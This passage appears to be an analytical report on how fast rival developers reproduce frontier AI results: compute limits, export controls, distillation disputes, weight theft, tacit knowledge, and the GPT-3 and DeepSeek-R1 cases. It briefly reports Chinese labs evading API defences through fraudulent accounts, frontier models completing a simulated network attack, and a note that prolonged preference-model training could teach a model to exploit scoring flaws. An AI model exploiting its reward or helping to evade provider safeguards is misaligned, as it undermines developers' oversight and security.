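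A chip's processing performance is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An Nvidia H200 chip is rated at about 15,800, so the limit allows roughly 760 of them. At 30 percent of their peak speed, they would take about six and a half months to do 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a strong Chinese model from September 2025. A year later, with a sixfold gain in efficiency, the same chips could produce an equally good model in about a month. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that any limit on compute has to keep falling as efficiency improves. Such a limit would probably become impossible to enforce if a dangerous model needed only one consumer chip.

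China's shortage of AI chips is partly its own government's choice. In January 2026 the US government began to consider licences for H200 sales to China case by case, but Beijing restricts these imports because it wants Chinese companies to use domestic chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them, without saying why. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. That is about 3 percent of all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025, which Epoch AI counts as equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100s.

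Chinese companies say the restrictions hurt them. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Yet Chinese developers had already achieved much with limited compute. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months, using less training compute. Among models whose compute Scher could estimate with reasonable confidence, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reached its score with the least compute.

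It's hard to know how scarce compute was for Chinese developers. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. The Indian Express describes a report that draws a similar conclusion from numerical patterns in the models' published weights. These patterns are indirect evidence, and they don't show whether a company smuggled the chips or rented them abroad. If the claim is right, the companies used Blackwell chips despite the controls, so their models are much weaker evidence of what a developer could do with only the chips it can buy legally.

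### Which followers have to wait

The table applies the waiting-time formula to followers with different amounts of compute, assuming that their budgets stay constant and that they know what works.

| Follower's compute, as a share of the leader's | Cost falls 3× a year | Cost falls 6× a year | Cost falls 16× a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One third | 1 year | 7 months | 5 months |
| One tenth | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 10 months |
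| One hundredth | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |
| One ten-thousandth | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 3.3 years |

A lack of compute will rarely delay another frontier developer, or one of the largest technology companies, by more than about a year. The leading start-ups, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, together had only about 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so others have plenty of chips.

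Companies the size of MiniMax face a longer wait. MiniMax's research compute cost about 1/35 as much as OpenAI's, which implies a wait of just over three years at 3×, two years at 6×, or 15 months at 16×. Growing budgets would shorten these waits. A university department or a small group of enthusiasts might have to wait most of a decade at the slowest rate. The longest waits in the last column are doubtful because they assume that a rate measured over about two years will continue.

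A follower that has to repeat the leader's search for a recipe could need ten times as much compute as one that already knows it, based on OpenAI's spending in 2024. That adds 2.1 years to the wait at a rate of 3× a year, 1.3 years at 6× and 10 months at 16×. For a developer with limited compute, learning what worked may therefore help as much as having ten times the compute.

Anyone who obtains a model's weights doesn't have to wait for training but still needs computing power to run the model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the price of running open-weight models at a fixed level of performance by about 3.2× a year, not counting savings from cheaper chips. At that rate, the search by OpenAI's agents that Willison priced at $15 million would cost just under $1.5 million two years later. A small company could afford to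 run a few agents long before it could afford to run 10,000.

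## How techniques and know-how reach other developers

How much a follower learns about the leader's methods depends on how the information reaches it. The follower may learn from a news report only that a capability exists, or it may hire someone who helped build the system.

### News, papers and code

News of a rival's success spreads within hours. It doesn't reveal the method, but it raises the amount others will spend looking for one. Suppose a search costs $100 million and a company thinks it has a one in five chance of success. The search is worthwhile only if the capability is worth more than $500 million. If an announcement raises the chance to 70 percent, the capability need only be worth more than about $143 million. A leader can prevent this only by hiding its success, and rumours get out, as they did with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort.

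In September 2024 OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 and disclosed little about its training. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that several other developers had reasoning models within months, and compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister showed in 1954 that it was possible. But the announcement doesn't fully explain how quickly other developers followed. DeepSeek had published GRPO, the method it later used to train its reasoning model R1, seven months before OpenAI announced o1.

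A paper also conveys the method, and readers can try it the same week. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it described the training and even listed approaches that had failed, which companies seldom disclose. Within days, a group at Berkeley used reinforcement learning to teach a 3-billion-parameter model to reason through the number puzzle Countdown, for about $30 of computing. This reproduced the effect but came nowhere near R1's abilities, which also required a strong pretrained model and far more compute. Papers leave things out, too, and can easily omit a detail like the more precise arithmetic that helped so much in Khatri and colleagues' experiments.

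Released code fills some of these gaps. OpenAI did not release the software it used to train GPT-3, so Nvidia's engineers had to work out their own way of spreading such a large model over thousands of chips. They published their code, and Meta, AI21 Labs and two volunteer-led projects built on it. One of the volunteers called it fast but frustrating to extend, and it saved its users little of the compute needed for training.

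Public methods also help the leader. Large companies read the open literature, as Epoch AI points out, so a paper that makes everyone twice as efficient does not narrow a tenfold gap in compute.

### Open weights

When a developer releases a model's weights, other developers have the finished capability as soon as they download them. They can also train the model further or use it to generate training data for another one.

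Thinking Machines is an American start-up led by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. It pretrained its model Inkling independently, then began the next stage of training with data from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model made by Moonshot AI in Beijing, according to *America's Open-Model Paradox* by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Sequoia notes that an American company could lawfully learn from a Chinese model this way, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid the same use of their models.

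This channel depends on the owner's willingness to publish, which can change quickly. After DeepSeek released R1's weights, Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models. More recently Alibaba has leaned towards keeping its models closed, according to Epoch AI.

### Staff who change employer

Researchers who change employers take with them much of what papers omit, such as which ideas failed and which odd results turned out to be bugs. Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines in February 2025 with a team largely from OpenAI. Two of her co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

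The law does little to slow this down. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, though departing employees may not take documents or disclose trade secrets. Pay probably matters more. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese researchers who move to American institutions stay there. A Chinese follower may therefore lose more know-how than it gains when researchers change jobs, whereas a new company in San Francisco can recruit from nearby developers.

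A former employee's knowledge also goes out of date. Someone who left the leading developer a year ago can explain last year's methods, which may be enough to reproduce last year's model.

### The distillation disputes

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a US congressional committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models by distilling them. OpenAI also claimed to have detected new attempts to evade its defences (Taipei Times, 2026). *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reported that DeepSeek had not replied publicly eleven days later.

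In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release, which shows that distillation can begin almost as soon as a model goes on sale.

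Anthropic said it was highly confident that it had traced the accounts correctly, but outsiders can't check the data it used. It also has a stake in the argument, since it supports export controls on chips and presents distillation as a reason for them.

In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). US officials claimed that Moonshot had used it to build Kimi K3. Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, replied that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, implying that 15 days was too short to train a frontier model (quoted in Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). If his dates are right, Fable can't have contributed to most of K3's training, though Moonshot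 could have added a short final round of training on Fable's outputs.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation on 8 September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name six Chinese developers and call distillation the "critical core" of their model development. The agencies also repeat the claim that Moonshot used Fable for K3.

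Some details in the agencies' advisory are inconsistent. It lists twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 the next month, and at least eight of the twelve models came out after that. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the advisory doesn't say so. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download from OpenAI. These problems make the advisory a poor source for how much any particular model owes to distillation, but they don't show that the accusation is false, and the agencies may have evidence they haven't published.

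China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as common practice, including among American companies, Chen and Li (2026) reported in the state-run Global Times (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry is correct about American companies, since Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

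### How much ability outputs convey

In the original 2015 form of distillation, the student model learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. Developers now usually train the student on text the teacher generates, which Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes as a kind of synthetic data. Text contains less information than the probabilities, but it can still contain a lot.

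DeepSeek showed this by training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on text from R1. The table gives their scores on AIME (a difficult mathematics competition), MATH (a collection of somewhat easier problems) and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions). R1 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
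| Student with 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 7 billion weights | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student performed nearly as well as its teacher. The smallest did well on MATH, but on GPQA it scored not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Alibaba had already trained these models extensively, so not all of their ability came from R1.

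*The Distillation Game* (2026) measured how much more a model gains from training on worked solutions than on answers alone. A model with 3 billion weights solved 0.8 percent of a set of school-level word problems before this training, 3.4 percent after training on questions and answers alone, and 52 to 55 percent after training on worked solutions from OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's models. On the harder MATH problems, it solved 11 percent after training on answers alone and only 12 to 16 percent after training on worked solutions. The jump on the easier problems probably overstates how much the model learned, because Meta's own fully trained version of the same model scores about 78 percent on them. The starting model may mostly have needed to learn how to set out a solution.

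A stronger teacher model isn't always better. Small models can struggle to imitate long or difficult reasoning, although *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that the advantages of a stronger teacher can outweigh this difficulty. It recommends first checking that distillation improves the student at all. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that his impression from fully open projects is different, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model that nobody expected.

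Distillation takes a modest amount of text. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude, which would be about 7,700 tokens per exchange. At that length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would have produced a little over 1 billion tokens, so Claude was probably a minor source for DeepSeek, however much it took from OpenAI.

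Lambert thinks distillation matters most early in post-training, when perhaps a million good examples teach a model to reason or introduce it to a new subject. The developer then has to filter more data and do extensive reinforcement learning, and this later work contributes more to final performance than it used to. He expects distillation to keep losing importance, and thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also says Chinese progress would not slow much without distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing it would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent start-ups more than large technology companies with their own data.

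None of these writers can see the companies' training data, but their view fits the experiments better than the agencies' "critical core" does. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a follower several times more efficient, but not ten times. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (another name for Z.ai) combined, so distillation would narrow that gap without closing it. Distillation also can't begin until a follower can use the model. A leader that keeps its best system internal, or sells it only to selected customers, withholds most of the outputs that followers would train on.

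### Theft

A thief who copies the weights gets the leader's capability as it stood that day. Leaked weights can spread quickly. In 2023 Meta began sharing its first LLaMA models with approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the American research institute RAND, is the standard study of how to protect model weights from theft. Sella Nevo and colleagues identified 38 distinct ways an attacker might obtain a model's weights and defined five levels of security. The first should stop amateurs, and the fifth should stop even the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Nevo's team concluded that companies could not yet reach the fifth level and would need help from national security agencies. Some of the measures take years to put in place, so a developer has to start before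 it has the model it wants to protect.

The best documented recent case involved designs rather than weights. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages to his personal account. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. While still at Google he had started a company in China, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The jury didn't have to decide whether he could. The documents might save a competent team years of work, or the team might fail to get the system running because it couldn't ask the engineers who built it for help.

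### Lasers, bombs and fighter aircraft

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a new type of carbon dioxide laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had built. He interviewed the scientists and found that none of them had got one working from published accounts alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who had already built one, and contact with a well-informed person who hadn't was not enough. Even a physicist with a working laser had trouble getting a second one to work.

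This is partly because the builders didn't know everything they were doing right. For example, some of the wires had to be short. People who copied a working laser's layout got this right without thinking about it, while people who worked from a diagram could easily get it wrong.

Collins's sample was small, and the laboratories with good contacts may have been more capable anyway. He also studied the laser when it was new. Once somebody notices that the length of a wire matters, they can tell others in one sentence, and laboratories were later able to buy such lasers ready-made. He may therefore have found a delay before knowledge gets written down rather than a permanent limit on what writing can convey.

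In 1995, after interviewing American nuclear weapons designers, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that so much of the work depends on judgement that the world could partly "uninvent" the bomb if a generation passed without anyone designing or testing one. They pointed out that later programmes often took as long as the first, even though everyone knew by then that a bomb was possible. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American design from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but did not test a copy until four years after the war ended.

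Much of that time went on producing the uranium and plutonium, which reflects a shortage of resources rather than skill. An experiment from the 1960s also points the other way. The Livermore laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using only public information, and within about three years they produced a design the laboratory considered credible. Nobody built it, so the experiment tested only what people can work out on paper, while MacKenzie and Spinardi were also concerned with making a device and knowing that it will work.

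Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in 2019 that imitating advanced weapons has become harder over time. Before the First World War, Germany needed only about three years to build battleships of the same type as Britain's new HMS Dreadnought. China had much more trouble matching the American F-22 fighter, particularly its engines, despite heavy spending and extensive espionage. In their account, a modern aircraft has so many interacting parts that no set of stolen files contains all the knowledge needed to make it. That knowledge is spread across thousands of people and their suppliers.

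Two main cases can't establish a trend over a century, and a fighter is an unusually demanding product. A rival may also not need to copy the fighter. China, for example, would offset the F-22's advantage if it had a missile that could defeat the aircraft.

### Whether training large models is like this

AI differs from all three cases because its product is a file. A copied set of weights behaves like the original, apart from tiny rounding differences, whereas a copied laser may fail because of a wire. Followers can also buy chips ready-made, if export rules allow it, while China had to learn to make its own jet engines. Experiments also give quick feedback, since a researcher can often see within hours that a small model is learning badly.

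The resemblance is much closer when a developer trains a very large model for the first time. The developer can't practise often because each run is so expensive. Changes that each work alone may clash, for instance when one saves time by storing numbers in a form that another can't use. Fixing this takes someone who knows the whole system. Hardware faults also interrupt training. They contributed to at least 35 manual restarts in two months when Meta trained OPT-175B. Meta published its log of the run, so other developers could read about the failures instead of having to experience them all.

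The record of new companies suggests that experienced staff help a great deal. Several of the people behind GPT-3 left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and helped found Anthropic. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 on most of the tests Anthropic published. Musk recruited xAI's founding team in 2023, largely from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, and two years later xAI's Grok 4 was about as good as GPT-5. Apple had far more money than either company started with, yet it announced in January 2026 that it would base its next models on Google's Gemini.

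This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staff. xAI also bought an enormous number of chips and used OpenAI's outputs, while Apple spent much less on AI than its rivals. Meta is a better test. It had money, chips and a large research staff, but its Llama 4 still disappointed many users in 2025. Its managers apparently concluded that they lacked the right people, because they then offered researchers at other companies pay packages, some reportedly worth $100 million or more.

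DeepSeek is the main example of a developer that didn't get its experience by hiring from the leading American companies. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined the careers of about 200 of its researchers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. DeepSeek gained much of its experience by training a series of steadily larger models from 2023 onwards, with help from published research. A team that can afford to practise can evidently acquire the tacit knowledge itself within a couple of years, so hiring experts saves time but isn't essential.

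AI models may shorten that apprenticeship. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to write and check its software. An assistant trained on a lot of working code can help with many of the bugs that once required an experienced colleague, but it is less likely to be able to supply a technique that a frontier company discovered recently.

### What secrecy has changed

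OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its design and the make-up of its training text. The company's 2023 report on GPT-4 left all of this out, citing competition and safety. With o1, OpenAI also began showing users only a summary of the model's reasoning. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back strategically important papers for six months. The average score on a Stanford-led index of how much AI developers disclose fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the index's criteria also changed.

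It is harder to establish whether secrecy slows followers. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI announced o1, although OpenAI had concealed both the method and the model's reasoning. DeepSeek might have taken two months if OpenAI had published everything, but nobody can test that. Since 2023, followers have also had more money, more chips and better open models to start from, and any of these could hide the effect of secrecy.

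There is some direct evidence that developers can learn techniques from another model's outputs. In *The Distillation Game*, a student model learned less from summaries of another model's reasoning than from the full reasoning, but still a useful amount. Lambert thinks that outputs without the reasoning are very hard to train on. The followers MiniMax and Z.ai use most of their research compute for work other than final training runs, which suggests that they can't easily find out what has worked elsewhere. But they might be using it to find improvements of their own.

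Secrecy works only while everyone who knows a method keeps it secret. Nvidia published software that served the same purpose as OpenAI's private tools for GPT-3, and DeepSeek published a working way to train a reasoning model, so other developers no longer had to rediscover either.

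## Cases in which a frontier result was reproduced, and cases in which it was not

OpenAI published most of the method for GPT-3, yet nearly two years passed before anyone replicated it. It published very little about its reasoning model o1, and DeepSeek had a comparable model in about four months. So secrecy alone doesn't explain how long others take to reproduce a result.

### GPT-3

GPT-3 differed from its predecessor, GPT-2, mainly in size. It had more than a hundred times as many weights, and it could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt. OpenAI's May 2020 paper described the design and the training settings, but the company did not release the weights or the training software.

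*Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Ben Cottier, Rethink Priorities, late 2022) traces how other developers followed OpenAI's GPT-3. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published. The first successful explicit replication, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after publication. By then other developers had trained nine models of the same general kind, including Gopher, but each differed from GPT-3 in some way, such as its size, its vocabulary or the language of its training text.

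The table gives Cottier's estimates, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including trial and error | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Much of the saving came from better chips. Meta used Nvidia's A100, which can be up to six times as efficient for this work as the V100 that OpenAI used. Knowing that the method worked seems to have saved less than one might expect. Meta's total cost was about 3.5 times that of its final run, and OpenAI's was about 4 times, though both totals are rough.

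Cottier also estimated how much OpenAI's disclosures helped followers. Publishing all the training settings saves a follower about 8 percent of its compute, and the lack of public training code delayed Meta by about two weeks. Both effects are far too small to explain a gap of 23 months.

Meta's run needed a lot of attention. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) say in *OPT* that they mostly kept OpenAI's settings to reduce the risk of instability. They trained on 992 chips, which at top speed could have finished in about 25 days, but the run took about two months, partly because of hardware failures. The loss also diverged several times, and the team had to go back to a saved state and lower the learning rate. In the middle of the run they tried a different rule for adjusting the weights, but progress stalled and they switched back.

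OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tests and did worse on three. On three others, both the OPT and GPT-3 models gave erratic results. Cottier counts a model as a replication if it has the same design as the original and performs within 2 percent of it. OPT-175B was about 2 percent worse on average, so it only just qualified.

GPT-3 probably didn't depend on a lucky training run, since about ten teams built comparable models with different text, different random seeds and often different designs. Teams whose runs failed may not have published, so these successes don't show that every attempt would work. One researcher told Cottier that a team needs enough compute to train the model several times, because the first attempt will probably fail.

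### What held GPT-3's followers back

The biggest obstacle for most followers was compute, and the next was finding engineers who could manage such a large training run. More of one could partly make up for less of the other. Cottier estimates that by May 2022 only the top three to seven AI developers could have replicated GPT-3 with a total compute budget of $2 million. With $10 million, about four people with two years of full-time experience on large models could have done it, because the budget would have covered some failures.

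DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers. But according to Cottier, they were not convinced that much larger language models would be so useful, or that the gains from scaling were so predictable, until OpenAI succeeded with GPT-3. DeepMind, which was already interested in scaling, overtook GPT-3 in seven months. Google was paying less attention and took about 18 months.

GPT-3 looks more like the result of unusual judgement than of luck. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on it based on scaling laws that it had published four months before the GPT-3 paper, so rivals could have read them too.

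Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had published neither paper, it would have taken six months for anyone else to find the scaling laws or build a model as capable as GPT-3, with a 90 percent range of 1 to 18 months. One reason to expect a short wait is that DeepMind was apparently already developing predecessors of Gopher. But nobody else announced a comparable model until May 2021. Building one takes less than a year, so the other developers probably started after they heard about GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, also told Cottier that GPT-3 had given DeepMind an extra push.

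The six-month figure is uncertain. When Cottier extrapolated the growth of training compute, one of his methods, he found that GPT-3 was between 9 and 75 months ahead of the trend, depending on which models he included. After combining several methods he settled on 11 months, then lowered this to six because interest in large language models had been growing since 2018. He says that many of his conclusions depend on intuition and a few cases from one field. Still, six months is much closer to the gap one would expect for a capability that other developers could ordinarily reach than to the years one would expect for a lucky find.

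### How publication delays distort the gap

Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that OpenAI published GPT-3 seven months after training it and could have done so four months sooner. DeepMind had Gopher in December 2020 and published a year later, about nine months after it could have. Both companies seem to have delayed partly because they didn't want a powerful model to spread before people understood its dangers.

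The gap between the two models depends on which dates are compared. DeepMind finished its model seven months after OpenAI published, and about 14 months after OpenAI finished its own model, if Cottier's guess is right. DeepMind published about a year and a half after OpenAI did. Outsiders could see only the publications at the time, so someone who surveyed the field in mid-2021 would have concluded that DeepMind had not caught up.

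Attention also lagged behind publication. OpenAI released the paper without its usual blog post, and hardly anyone searched for GPT-3 in the first six weeks. Interest jumped in mid-July 2020, when people with early access began to post examples of it writing working code. Cottier ranks this publicity above sponsored compute and free software among the factors that sped up the developers who followed OpenAI.

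### The volunteers who stopped at 20 billion weights

The only other explicit attempt that Cottier found was GPT-NeoX, by EleutherAI. The group formed in July 2020 to build a public replication of GPT-3, and most of its early members were software engineers and hobbyists, according to its own history in *EleutherAI* (2022). Google lent it computing power, but not enough. A cloud company, CoreWeave, then provided chips for free, partly to test its own equipment. In February 2022 EleutherAI released a model that had 20 billion weights, about a ninth as many as GPT-3, and took roughly 30 percent as much compute to train.

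Cottier lists EleutherAI's attempt as a failed replication. EleutherAI also chose to stop, but a group that can't get enough chips has a good reason to do so, and it had even less reason to continue once Meta was sharing OPT-175B with researchers. Nobody learned whether the volunteers could have managed the full-sized run. Sid Black, the main contributor, thought there was a 40 to 50 percent chance that they had the skill and lacked only the compute. Cottier thinks this is too high, because they would have met problems they hadn't foreseen, but he puts the chance above 20 percent.

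### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. The model worked through a problem at length before answering, which made it much better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, but did not say which problems it had used or how it had scored the answers.

By November 2024, several Chinese companies had announced models of the same type as o1. *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) lists Moonshot's k0-math, Kunlun's Skywork o1, DeepSeek-R1-Lite and some open projects among the attempts to reproduce it. The researchers also report that their model surpassed o1-preview after simple distillation. That result reproduces the capability, but it doesn't show that they could have found it without a model to copy.

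DeepSeek released the full R1 on 20 January 2025. In the same week, Moonshot presented Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model also trained with reinforcement learning. The two companies must have done most of this work without seeing each other's results, though both had seen o1. DeepSeek's earlier work on GRPO is better evidence that o1 wasn't a lucky find, because the company was using the method on mathematics before OpenAI announced o1.

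Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe two models. They made the simpler one, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first showing it any examples of good reasoning. In each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. A program checked the final answers, or ran the model's code against tests, and gave a reward for a correct result and another for using the required format. GRPO then gave each attempt a score of

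A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation),

where r is the reward for that attempt and the mean and standard deviation come from all 16 attempts at the same question. If 4 of the 16 are correct and only correctness counts, each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over 10,400 training steps. Its answers also grew longer, and it often checked its work or tried another approach. The answers were hard to read, however, and sometimes mixed Chinese with English.

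To make R1, DeepSeek started again from the pretrained model. It trained the model on a few thousand readable examples, then with reinforcement learning, then on about 800,000 selected examples, and finally with more reinforcement learning. The order and amount of each step mattered. After the readable examples, the AIME score was only 59.0 percent, well below R1-Zero's, but it ended at 79.8 percent. In the last stage, DeepSeek used a model of human preferences to score some answers, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because using it for longer could teach the model to exploit flaws in the scoring. A developer trying to reproduce R1 without these details could easily have given up too early or trained for too long.

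The training was cheap by frontier standards. According to heise online's *Deepseek-R1*, DeepSeek used 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips and spent $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that the pretrained model had already cost about $6 million. These figures probably leave out most of the earlier experiments, but they suggest that a developer with a strong pretrained model could add this kind of reasoning for about a twentieth of what the pretrained model had cost.

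### Whether DeepSeek needed OpenAI's outputs

Researchers at OpenAI suspected distillation soon after R1 appeared. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s peer reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. However, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in their pretraining text contained many answers written by those models, though they say they didn't add such text deliberately.

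DeepSeek hasn't published its training data, so outsiders can't check whether its model learned from OpenAI's outputs. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed DeepSeek's paper, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other groups' replications suggest DeepSeek's recipe is good enough without OpenAI's examples. This is a reasonable argument about the reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show how much the pretrained model gained from OpenAI, because the other groups also started from recent models, which were trained on web text that included a lot of AI-generated material. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment at full scale using only text from before ChatGPT.

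### How others repeated R1

DeepSeek released R1's weights but not its training data or full settings, and many groups tried to work out the rest. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) collects their results. Most groups trained a smaller model on worked solutions, usually written by R1. The table compares models with 32 billion weights on the 2024 AIME.

| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 |
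| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's own student model | 800,000 | 72.6% |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7% |
| Light-R1 | about 79,000 | 73.0% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the top three scores are effectively tied. Light-R1 reached that level with about a tenth of DeepSeek's data, but LIMO's 817 examples, carefully chosen from several sources, weren't enough to do so. Only the Light-R1 and LIMO teams clearly describe removing test problems from their training data, so some other scores in the survey may be too high. Zhang, Deng and colleagues note that several of the public collections contained problems from MATH500, another common test.

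Fewer groups tested whether reinforcement learning could produce R1's abilities without R1's outputs. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025) describes one such test, Logic-RL, in which a 7-billion-weight model also began to reconsider its own answers. This reproduced part of the effect in a model far smaller than R1, which has 671 billion weights. So the method works for other people, but the small projects provide little evidence of how often it would succeed at full size.

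R1 also didn't match o1 at everything, so whether DeepSeek reproduced o1 in four months depends on the task. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) compared the two on an open-ended task in which a player combines elements to discover new ones. R1 came close to human performance but fell short of o1, and more of the new combinations it tried failed. DeepSeek reports that R1 was not much better than its ordinary model at software engineering, because software engineering tests take so long to run that it had done little reinforcement learning on those tasks.

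### Breaking into a practice network

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step simulated network attack built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. By May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

A month is too short to plan, train and test a frontier model, so OpenAI must have done most of the work on GPT-5.5 before it could have learned of Anthropic's result. The announcement therefore can't explain much of GPT-5.5's success. That two companies separately reached the same difficult target at nearly the same time is good evidence that neither needed rare luck. They may still have shared some ideas through staff or published research. Neither has disclosed enough about its training for outsiders to compare their resources.

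The order in which they finished is less informative. Suppose a model must complete all 32 steps and has the same independent chance of success at each.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 3.4% | 29% |
| 93% | 9.8% | 64% |
| 96.3% | 30% | 97% |

A small improvement in reliability at each step turns a model that nearly always fails into one that succeeds three times in ten. The numbers are only illustrative, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model may recover from mistakes. But the example shows why rivals with similar models can pass such a test within weeks of each other, and why a slightly weaker model could come first by chance. Equal scores also don't prove equal ability, because a model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

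Running a finished model again takes little compute. If it succeeds 30 percent of the time, three independent attempts give about a two in three chance of at least one success.

### AlphaFold

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It won a contest in November 2020 in which dozens of groups had to predict shapes that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. All the groups faced the same problems at the same time, so their results could be compared directly, and no other entrant was close.

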